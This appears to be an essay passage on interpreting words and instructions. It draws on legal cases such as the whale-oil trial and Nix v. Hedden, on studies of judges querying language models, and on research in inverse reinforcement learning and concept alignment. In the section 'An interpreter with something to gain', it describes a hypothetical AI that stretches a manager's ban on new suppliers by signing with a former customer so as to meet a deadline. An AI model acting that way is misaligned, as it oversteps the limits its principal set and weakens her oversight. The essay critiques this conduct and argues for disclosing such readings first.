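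His main witness was Samuel Mitchill, a former US senator and one of the country's leading naturalists, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Mitchill emphasised milk, live birth, lungs and a horizontal tail, according to Anderson's (2010) review of D. Graham Burnett's *Trying Leviathan* (2007), the main modern account of the trial. Maurice's lawyer, William Sampson, called witnesses to say that nearly everyone counted whales as fish and that "fish oil" ordinarily included whale oil. He also appealed to men who had served on whaleboats. Ritvo points out in *All the Fish of the Sea* that these men, unlike most naturalists, had seen living whales.

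The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice. Burnett writes that Mitchill left the courtroom "a laughingstock" (quoted in Marcus, 2018, *Whales on trial*).

Judd relied on a deep-cause reading, in which a fish is whatever has a fish's anatomy. Maurice's side combined a surface reading (whales have fins and live in the sea) with a conception reading (New Yorkers thought of them as fish). Sampson didn't strictly need to show that a whale was a fish, because the law was about fish oil, and a compound term can cover things that one of its parts doesn't, as "shellfish" covers oysters, which aren't fish.

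The experts agreed that whales were mammals, but Ritvo explains that they disagreed about which features should count most in classifying animals, so the verdict was not simply a defeat for science. Later biology hasn't given "fish" a tidy definition either. Anderson notes that a trout is more closely related to a whale than to a shark. Any complete branch of the family tree that contains both trout and sharks therefore also contains whales and people. An AI that looked to ancestry for the real meaning of "fish" would have to either count people as fish or exclude sharks.

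A tanner who buys adulterated oil to treat hides is cheated whether it came from a whale or a cod, so the law's purpose favours Maurice. But Shapiro, in another review of *Trying Leviathan*, traces the law to alleged adulteration of fish liver oil, and legislators who wanted to stop that had no obvious reason to inspect whale oil. Gideon Lee, the tanner who first proposed the law, said he had meant to include whales, but Peter Sharpe, the legislator who got it passed, had understood it to leave them out.

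Whale-oil merchants then lobbied the legislature, which limited inspection to fish liver oil. Judd had meanwhile asked for a new trial. Richard Riker, who presided over the court, waited until the new law had passed and then refused the request. He took the change as confirmation that the old law had covered whale oil. This doesn't follow, because legislators also change a law when they think a jury has misread it, and Sharpe could well have thought so.

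### Tomatoes and bumblebees

In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893, reproduced by FindLaw), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes that John Nix had imported from the West Indies were fruit or vegetables. The tariff of 1883 imposed a 10% duty on vegetables and none on fruit, and Nix sought a refund.

The Court first considered whether "fruit" or "vegetables" had a special meaning in the trade. Two dealers with 30 years' experience testified that neither did. One added that dealers used "fruit" only for parts of plants that contain seeds. This might have helped Nix, but the Court didn't treat it as a special meaning. Justice Gray accepted that botanists class tomatoes as fruit, along with cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But Nix lost because buyers and sellers of food called all of these vegetables, and people ate them with the main part of dinner, not as dessert. Counsel Stack's *Nix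 v. Hedden* records that the trial judge had reached the same result by relying on what he called the word's "popular and received meaning".

A stated definition can lead much further from ordinary speech. In 2018, conservation groups asked California's Fish and Game Commission to protect four species of bumblebee. The state's Endangered Species Act covers birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants, and doesn't mention insects. But section 45 of the same code defines "fish" to include molluscs, crustaceans, amphibians and invertebrates. Farming groups sued when the Commission accepted the petition. According to the National Sea Grant Law Center, the trial judge decided that "invertebrates" here meant those connected to a marine habitat.

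In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal judges disagreed. They held that section 45 supplied the Act's meaning of "fish", then asked whether it covered land animals. Their best evidence was the Trinity bristle snail, a land snail that the Commission had listed as rare in 1980. Legislators kept the existing listings when they passed the Act in 1984, and the snail could have qualified only as a fish. The judges still found the definition ambiguous, so they read it generously, as California courts do with laws that protect natural resources. The American Bar Association (2022) notes that the decision didn't depend on either the common or the scientific understanding of bees and fish.

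The snail shows that "fish" wasn't limited to animals that live in water. It is weaker evidence about bees, because a snail is also a mollusc, and section 45 lists molluscs separately. Other evidence suggested that the Act didn't cover bees. Early drafts named invertebrates, but the Senate removed the word. A Senate committee wrote that the bill would exclude all invertebrates, and in 1998 the state's Attorney General concluded that insects weren't eligible. The appeal judges called the committee mistaken and the Attorney General's opinion cursory. They preferred a report in which the wildlife department and its parent agency told legislators that the Commission already had the power to list invertebrates. So the judges relied largely on officials who had a stake in how far that power reached.

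### Which rule applies

These cases involve four rules. Courts follow a definition if the law states one, unless the context clearly requires something else. Otherwise they give a word its ordinary meaning, unless there is evidence that it has a technical one. They use the law's purpose mainly to choose between meanings the words leave open. The rules would have led to different results.

| | Whale oil | Tomatoes | Bumblebees |
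|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Fish oil | Vegetables | Not fish |
| Scientific meaning | Not fish oil | Fruit | Not fish |
| Stated definition | None | None | Fish, if it includes land invertebrates |
| Purpose | Probably favours inspection | Not discussed | Favours protection |
| Result | Judd owed the penalty | Nix owed the duty | The Commission could consider listing them |

A technical meaning can come from a trade rather than a science. In *Nix*, the Court asked how fruit dealers used the words because the tariff applied to what dealers imported. If dealers had used "fruit" in a special sense, that sense could have prevailed even if botanists didn't use it. An AI should also ask which specialists, if any, a request is addressed to. Tomatoes count as vegetables when a restaurant's chef orders vegetables, and as fruit when a botanist asks for examples of fruit to show her students.

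Purpose can matter more in a private request than in a court, because the AI can often find out what the purpose is. Suppose a host tells an AI to plan a dinner with no fish, and the AI is unsure whether prawns count. Prawns may be safe if a guest is allergic to fish, although the AI should check, but they are unsuitable if the guest is a vegetarian. If the host had said "no fish, and I'm counting shellfish", the AI should follow that definition without correcting the host.

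### When people let experts decide

Mitchill probably knew more about whale anatomy than anyone else in the courtroom, yet the jury didn't let him decide what "fish oil" meant. In other cases people do give experts that authority. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because others in his community could tell them apart. Similarly, someone can buy a gold ring without knowing how to test gold, because she relies on people who can.

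The philosopher Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it is in his wrists and fingers. The patient tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh, and the doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. The patient is surprised but accepts the correction and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

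Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and sensations, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes his thigh pain. What he tells his doctor there is true. Burge concludes that the two men have different thoughts, although nothing inside them differs. The first man's false belief is about arthritis, while the second man's belief is about something else.

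The argument depends on how we describe the first man before the doctor corrected him. A defender of the conception reading could say that the man had his own idea of arthritis, which allowed it to occur in a thigh, and that he replaced it with the doctor's. But like the honey buyer who learns what was in the jar, the man thinks he was wrong, not that he used the word differently. The conception reading can explain this by his deference to doctors, because he thought of arthritis partly as the disease that doctors call "arthritis".

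As with the thirsty traveller, what his word refers to doesn't settle what he wants. If he asked an AI to find a treatment for the arthritis in his thigh, the AI shouldn't close the request just because he has no such condition. He would still want the pain to stop.

A useful test of whether a person defers to experts is what she does when she learns their verdict. If a jeweller finds that a ring sold as gold is brass, the buyer wants a refund, so she cared about the property the jeweller tested. Someone who learns that a tomato is botanically a fruit still doesn't put tomatoes in her fruit salad. People tend to defer when their purpose depends on a difference they can't detect, as with medicines and precious metals. They have much less reason to defer when they choose things by taste or use, because they can judge those for themselves.

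Whether people defer to experts also depends on the setting. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023), by Kevin Tobia (who led the experiments on whether XYZ is water), Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse, reports five studies with 4,365 participants. Participants regularly took terms in laws to have technical legal meanings, even though judges usually presume that the public reads them in the ordinary way. The same person may therefore defer to experts about what "fish" means in a statute but not at a fish counter.

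An AI could certainly apply a standard that people already accept, for example by telling a patient what doctors mean by "arthritis", but it has a much weaker claim to people's deference when the standard is its own. People who ask for honey haven't agreed to be bound by the AI's forty kinds of honey, which nobody else uses. The patient trusts his doctor partly because medicine has public standards and he can get a second opinion. People may come to rely on AI systems in the same way for some words, but knowing more chemistry doesn't by itself give the systems that authority.

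Knowing about a thing also differs from knowing what someone meant by its name. Mitchill was an expert on whales, but the law's meaning depended on what New Yorkers called fish oil. An AI with a detailed model of the world has Mitchill's kind of expertise. To judge what people mean, it would also need to know how they use their words.

### Asking a language model what a word means

Language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of writing, might seem to have this second kind. Justice Gray had treated dictionaries only as aids to the Court's memory and relied on the judges' own sense of English. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court suggested that judges might also consult language models.

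James Snell, a landscaper, installed a trampoline at ground level in a client's garden. After a child was hurt on it, the client sued, and Snell's insurer refused to cover him because it didn't consider the work landscaping. The court decided for the insurer on another ground. In a separate opinion, Newsom described asking ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts. ChatGPT's answer was that it does, and Google's Bard gave the same answer.

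Newsom argued that the models had learned from the way ordinary people write, and that a judge could publish the questions and answers for anyone to check. He proposed using the models as one source of evidence among others. He acknowledged that the models can invent things, that some groups write less online than others, and that lawyers might try to manipulate the answers.

Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he considered whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him. He asked three models what the phrase meant, ten times each. The 30 answers varied in wording and detail but shared a common core. He thought the variation was tolerable, and perhaps even realistic, since ordinary people don't all define a phrase the same way.

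Changing the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which thirty answers to the same wording can't show. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues varied the format of questions about how legal language applied to particular facts. The changes could lead a model to a completely different conclusion, and the models' judgements correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the legal scholar Jonathan Choi similarly found that answers depended heavily on the phrasing of the question, the choice of model and the method of turning its output into a verdict. He also found that the further training companies use to make models more helpful can move their answers away from how people use words.

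A model can give different answers to the same question. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) gave three leading models 500 legal questions drawn from real cases and asked which side should win. Even with settings meant to remove randomness, the models answered between about 10% and 50% of the questions inconsistently, depending on the model. Deciding who should win a case is harder than reporting what a word means, so these rates may overstate the problem for a judge who only wants to know about "landscaping".

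Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may well give more consistent answers. But a consistent answer can still be wrong about usage, so the right check is to compare it with what people say. The choice of people matters too. Anderson reports that New Yorkers in 1818 generally used "fish" for any sea creature, while New Englanders, who hunted whales, tended to distinguish whales from fish. A model trained on text from both places might have given a single confident answer that was wrong in one of them.

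### An interpreter with something to gain

Sensitivity to wording creates an opportunity for anyone who wants a particular answer. Suppose a model says "yes" to one wording in five, and someone tries ten wordings. If the results are independent, the chance of getting at least one "yes" is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

A judge who published only that one answer would appear to have evidence for a conclusion that the model's answers contradicted about 80% of the time. Publishing all ten answers would let readers see this.

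An AI that carries out requests has a similar opportunity, and it doesn't need to consult another model. The more it knows, the more readings of a request it can defend. Suppose a manager tells an AI to fill a warehouse by Friday but not to sign contracts with new suppliers. The AI can't meet the deadline with the existing suppliers. It finds a firm that bought from the company ten years ago, decides that the firm is an old business partner and so not a new supplier, and signs a contract with it. The AI could argue reasonably for that reading, but it probably wouldn't have looked for one if the deadline had been a month away.

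A self-interested reading need not be dishonest. Maurice may have sincerely believed that whales were fish, but his income depended on inspections, and he resigned after the legislature exempted whale oil because he thought the position was no longer worth much. Judd had a financial interest in the opposite reading. Neither man decided the case, whereas an AI that interprets its own instructions is in effect both an interested party and the one who decides.

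Publicity lets other people catch an interpretation chosen for convenience. In the warehouse example, the AI would have to tell the manager before signing that it proposed to treat a customer from ten years ago as an existing supplier. She could reject this in a few seconds. A report after signing would be much less useful, because the contract would already bind the company.

An appeal gives the decision to someone who doesn't gain from it. In the bumblebee case, a trial judge rejected the Commission's reading, and appeal judges restored it. California's Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye explained that this neither endorsed nor rejected the result. For an AI, the reviewer could be the user or another person with authority over the task. A second copy of the same AI would be a poor choice because it would probably find the same arguments persuasive.

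Cantil-Sakauye pointed out that California's legislators could amend their law if they didn't want it to cover bees, and New York's legislators had amended theirs to exclude whale oil. A user can change an instruction far more quickly than a legislature can amend a law. But an AI shouldn't copy Riker and take a correction as proof that its earlier reading was right. When the manager says, "From now on, don't use firms we haven't dealt with this year", she may be stating what she meant from the start.

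Silence is also easy to misread. In 2015, California legislators amended section 45 without changing its substance, years after a court decision had applied it to endangered species. The appeal judges gave weight to this, presuming that the legislators knew of the decision and accepted it. That presumption has some basis for a legislature, which has staff to follow court decisions. But a manager with hundreds of contracts may not have noticed the one with the former customer, so the AI can't count her silence as permission to sign another.

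## An experiment on inferring how people see a situation along with what they want

An AI that misreads the manager's silence gets her preferences wrong because it is wrong about what she has seen. Any system that infers what people want from what they do can make the same mistake. The conception reading has a similar difficulty. It depends on how a person thinks of the thing she wants, and an AI would have to infer this because people rarely spell it out.

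Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard method for working out goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it sensible. If someone always leaves the spinach on her plate at home, the method infers that she dislikes spinach and predicts that she won't order it in a restaurant. Let $\zeta$ be the record of what she did and $R$ a candidate reward. Bayes' rule then gives

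$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}.$$

To calculate $P(\zeta \mid R)$, researchers usually assume that the person knew how the world works and chose the best actions for $R$, apart from random mistakes.

### Alice and the unlocked building

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the person knows how the world works. People plan with a simplified picture of their situation. Someone who hasn't noticed a bike lane may stand in it, and a system that assumes she knows about the lane could conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

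Their method infers the picture and the reward together. Let $T$ be the true rules about which actions lead where, and $\tilde{T}$ the rules as the person pictures them. Then

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(R, \tilde{T}) \times P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T}),$$

where $P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})$ is the probability of her actions if she wanted $R$ and planned with $\tilde{T}$. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the method divides the product for each combination of reward and picture by the total for all of them.

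In their example, Alice is looking for coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that can be reached only through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice thinks it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose we watch Alice on three mornings in different parts of the city. On the first morning, the bakery opens onto the street, and she goes there. On the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. We assume that when she thinks she can reach both, she picks her favourite 90% of the time. Before watching her, we consider all four combinations of preference and knowledge equally likely.

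| Alice prefers | She knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of her three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A system that assumes she knows about the buildings uses only the top two rows and assigns a 90% probability to her preferring fast food. A system that uses all four rows assigns an 83% probability to her preferring the bakery.

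The first morning matters because it was the only one on which Alice could have thought she had a choice regardless of whether she knew about the buildings. If we had watched only the other two mornings, even the system with all four rows would have leaned towards fast food, at 64%. Allowing for how a person sees the situation helps only if she has also made some choices that she understood, which is why the AI learned so little from the honey buyer's purchases under false labels.

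Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a system can do if it ignores the person's picture of the situation. The limit is proportional to the size of the person's misunderstanding and to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight each step of a plan gets relative to the step before. This factor is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding could in principle make the system do much worse in a long plan. The limit describes only the worst case, though, so it can't be used to estimate how much difference misunderstandings usually make.

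### What 100 people inferred

To test the method, the researchers turned Alice's city into three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Dark blue squares were walls, and light blue squares, called notches, were gaps in the walls. Each simulated walker either used the notches or treated them as walls, and preferred either the pink goal or the yellow one.

The hardest walker to interpret preferred pink but ignored the notches, so she reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The system that inferred only a reward concluded with high confidence that she preferred yellow. The system that also inferred how she saw the maze correctly concluded that she preferred pink, and it did about as well as the other system on the walkers who used the notches.

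The researchers then showed replays of the same walks to 100 people and asked them whether each walker knew about the notches and whether she preferred pink to yellow.

| Walker | Participants who got her preference right |
|---|---|
| Uses notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Ignores notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Uses notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with those of the system that inferred both picture and reward, and at 0.76 with those of the system that inferred only reward. But each correlation is based on only four points, one for each walker. The result for the hardest walker is more informative. Most participants understood her, and they could hardly have done so by counting her visits to each goal. Three in ten, however, made the same mistake as the system that inferred only reward.

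The instructions told the participants that the walkers always chose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it, and that a goal might seem out of reach to someone who wasn't paying attention to the notches. So the experiment shows that people can take another person's picture into account when reminded to, but not that they would think of it themselves. The participants and the system also had only two pictures to choose between. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might overlook, and that their simple model couldn't handle them.

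### Drivers who overlook the ice

Later researchers have tried the approach on harder tasks. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tried to infer what drivers fail to notice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and estimated these tendencies from 125 drives each. The estimates were good for ice and cones but poor for parked cars. Hitting a parked car was penalized so heavily that all drivers had a strong reason to watch for parked cars, so their driving was weak evidence of how likely they were to notice them otherwise.

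The researchers also checked whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice by inferring that she likes it. They let it add a bonus for driving on ice, but the result still matched her behaviour poorly. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the driver that IRL reconstructed crossed the first, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes never reached her destination. A system that ignores how a person sees her situation can therefore fail to find even a wrong explanation that fits her behaviour.

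Banerjee and colleagues recovered the tendencies of 215 simulated drivers in scenes taken from real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. They assumed they already knew what the drivers wanted, which made their problem easier than Alice's. They have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models in which paying attention takes effort, and which jointly estimate that effort and the person's reward from her choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods assume a person's way of acting stays fixed, and studies people who are still learning, as Alice would be if she tried a door one morning and found it open. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) presents a broader principle for designing AI systems, that an AI and a person have to match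 up their ways of representing a situation before anyone can usefully compare their values.

### Looking past the picture or working within it

An AI that has inferred how a person sees a situation can use her view to explain her mistakes, and then help her using what the AI itself knows. For example, it knows that the building is unlocked, so it can direct Alice to the bakery. Alternatively, the AI can let her view determine what would count as giving her what she wants, as the conception reading and Bilgrami's constraint require.

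Going by the facts and going by a person's view of them can lead an AI to different actions. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of young children who think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. Suppose a child asks a robot for the glass with more juice, and the short glass holds slightly more. A robot that goes by the actual amounts gives her the short glass, while one that goes by her belief gives her the tall one. If she is thirsty, the short glass serves her better, although she may not believe it. The robot could also pour the larger amount into the tall glass, which would satisfy her request under either approach.

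The maze experiment supports looking past a person's picture of a situation to find what she wants. It doesn't show whether an AI should ever work within that picture, because the walkers were wrong only about which moves were possible. The pink goal was the same square for the walker, the system and the participants, so nobody had to decide what would count as reaching it. That was the difficult part in the cases of honey, water and the dead father's wishes. A test of that question would need a goal that the person and the AI divide up differently, and a way to know the right answer. In the mazes, the researchers knew it because they had programmed the walkers' preferences.

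### Masha's question about lunch

The formula for joint inference puts everything a person values into $R$ and everything she believes about her options into $\tilde{T}$. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that the $R$ recovered by IRL represents a person's preferences, not the reward in her own mind that helped to produce them. Aronowitz (2024) raises a more radical objection in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, arguing that some of a person's values lie in the way she groups her options. If so, an AI would have a reason to work within the person's picture of her situation.

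Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and kept the rule against mixing meat and dairy. Masha is now an atheist, and her choices and feelings fit her secular life. But she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy when she plans lunch, and still thinks of a day as ending at sunset. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and in a sense still values parts of the life she left.

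Aronowitz's argument begins with the fact that everyday decisions don't come with a fixed list of options. Someone planning lunch has to group the possibilities, and the grouping can affect what they eat. Asking "Meat or dairy?" may lead to a different meal from asking "Spicy or mild?" People's groupings don't depend only on what they currently value. In one experiment she describes, French speakers watching a video were more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when someone changed direction. French tends to use a new verb for the new direction, while German often uses one verb for the whole movement.

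She then contrasts people with robots designed for a single job. A robot that trims the hedges of a maze needs to represent their height, while one that just has to find the way out needs only a floor plan. Each robot's grouping merely reflects its goal, and the designer could work it out from the goal. Masha's grouping can't merely reflect her current goals, because it conflicts with them. Yet it carries information about values and has an intelligible history. Aronowitz concludes that such groupings are part of what it is for a person to value things.

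If she is right, an AI with a finer model could erase a value without violating any preference Masha would state. Suppose it plans her lunches by comparing hundreds of dishes on price, spiciness and 50 nutrients. Masha likes every meal, but the question of meat or dairy no longer comes up.

The weak point is the inference that if Masha's current goals don't explain this grouping, it is part of what she values. French speakers don't care more about changes of direction than German speakers do, so a grouping can be stable and independent of a person's goals without containing a value. Masha's question may be a habit that no longer serves a purpose, like reaching for a light switch where it was in her old house. Aronowitz says she found no studies of whether past values persist in people's current groupings, and she infers that they do from evidence that memories are slow to update.

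Suppose someone serves Masha a lasagne with meat and cheese. If it doesn't bother her, then or later, it's hard to see what she has lost. If it does, she probably still has the value, but the evidence for it is her discomfort, which we could explain without locating any values in her groupings. In both cases we learn what she values from her reaction, and the grouping only helps us decide where to look.

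Aronowitz has a better example in Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds among those he considers. When he buys windows, he considers only single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating matters more to birds. If he consistently fails to think of such things, we can fairly doubt how much he cares about birds, since caring about something does seem to involve noticing what affects it. But this shows only that some values require certain groupings, not that every grouping contains a value. An AI meant to help Hamza would mention the coating, even though his grouping leaves it out.

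Some groupings also don't deserve protection. Aronowitz cites the philosopher Charles Mills on "white ignorance", a pattern of inattention in which people fail to consider the situation of those who aren't white. An AI that treated every grouping as a value would help preserve this pattern. Aronowitz's own view doesn't require that, since she thinks an ambivalent person can resolve the conflict by changing either their grouping or their stated values.

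The person, not the AI, should make that change, and the AI can leave it to them without settling where values are located. Before it drops the question of meat or dairy, it can tell Masha that she usually plans her lunches this way and ask whether she wants to continue. She may say that she hadn't noticed and doesn't care, or she may find that she would rather keep the two apart.

### When a coarse idea survives in a finer model

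Masha can keep her distinction only if the AI's model can still represent it. A table of nutrients might not record whether the protein in a dish came from beef or cheese.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions that guarantee an idea in one model can be recovered from another. They assume that two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain the connection between them differently. The finer model must satisfy mediation, which means that once we know its hidden variable, learning about one part doesn't help us predict the other. The coarse idea must satisfy redundancy, which means that we can work it out from either part alone. When both conditions hold, the finer variable determines the coarse idea, because the coarse idea contains only information that the two parts share, and the finer variable captures all of that information.

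They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose a person describes coins only as favouring heads or tails, while an AI tracks the exact bias, such as 63.1% heads. Someone tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000. If we know the exact bias, we learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the AI's variable satisfies mediation. We can also work out which side the coin favours from either batch alone, unless the coin is almost fair, so the person's description comes close to satisfying redundancy. The AI can therefore recover that description from the exact bias with almost no loss.

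Wentworth and Lorell also show how much can go missing when the conditions hold only approximately. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair toss. If every bias is equally likely, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the other. Let $C$ be the winning side in the first batch, $B$ the exact bias, and $H(C \mid B)$ the uncertainty about $C$ that remains once we know $B$. Mediation holds exactly here, so its error is 0, and the theorem gives

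$$H(C \mid B) \le 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}.$$

Most of the uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair. A person whose only categories are "favours heads" and "favours tails" has no good description for those coins anyway.

An idea that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is one, because it can be measured from any reasonably large portion of the gas and accounts for everything that distant portions have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if a person's idea satisfies mediation, the idea is guaranteed to be recoverable from every other model that satisfies mediation only if the idea also satisfies redundancy.

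Masha's distinction does well on this test because the recipe and the finished dish would each show whether a lunch contains meat or dairy. An AI whose model fully explains how the dish depends on the recipe can therefore recover the distinction. The theorem doesn't apply to the nutrient table, which doesn't explain everything that the recipe and the dish share. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an AI will use a distinction that its model contains. Wentworth and Lorell add that agents still have to match words to variables, which was also the hard part of finding a translator for the diamond in the vault.

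The honey example shows a more serious limit. For ordinary jars, either the taste or the beekeeper's records is enough to identify honey. For the tasteless jar, the two conflict, so they are no longer redundant and the guarantee no longer holds. An AI may learn in a world where the coarse idea translates perfectly, then act in a way that separates features that had always occurred together.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

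An AI could also teach a person its finer concept and let her decide whether it matters to her. Researchers have tried this kind of teaching in chess with AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its neural network, although the program had never seen a human game.

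Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They searched the network's internal activity for simple patterns that distinguished the sequences of moves it favoured from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if examples of it could teach a weaker version of AlphaZero to play similar positions better, and if it matched AlphaZero's games more closely than human games. The first requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest.

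Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
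| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

This is encouraging, but four people are a very small sample, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general instead of learning particular concepts, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. They present the study as a proof of concept.

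The grandmasters also never received a name or description for any concept, and Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only roughly. One involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's position and later giving up the queen to exploit it. The lack of a description may not matter in chess, where a player can pick up an idea from examples and use it without putting it into words. But a person who can't say what distinguishes two kinds of honey will find it hard to say whether she cares about the difference.

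The chess example also doesn't raise the question of what people want, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters were all trying to play winning chess, and the program's concepts gave the grandmasters better means to that goal. A new concept of honey, however, could give someone a new thing to want. Aronowitz imagines Zaid, who has no interest in birds but makes plans with a brother who loves them. Zaid gradually starts to sort his options by how they affect birds. She thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure others will find that intuitive. Whether or not it gives him a reason, the habit could well change what he wants. An AI that taught people its own categories might change what they want in the same way, and they might not notice.

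Teaching also takes time. The grandmasters spent a long time on each puzzle, and few people would study forty kinds of honey before buying a jar. An AI can usually teach a person just the distinction that affects her choice, in her own words. This leaves the decision to her, as do the methods that generate rival concepts and ask a person to choose.

The AI only needs to tell Alice that the building is unlocked. If she then walks through it to the bakery, the AI was probably right about both how she saw the situation and what she wanted. If she still goes to the fast-food restaurant, the AI should reconsider what it thought she wanted.
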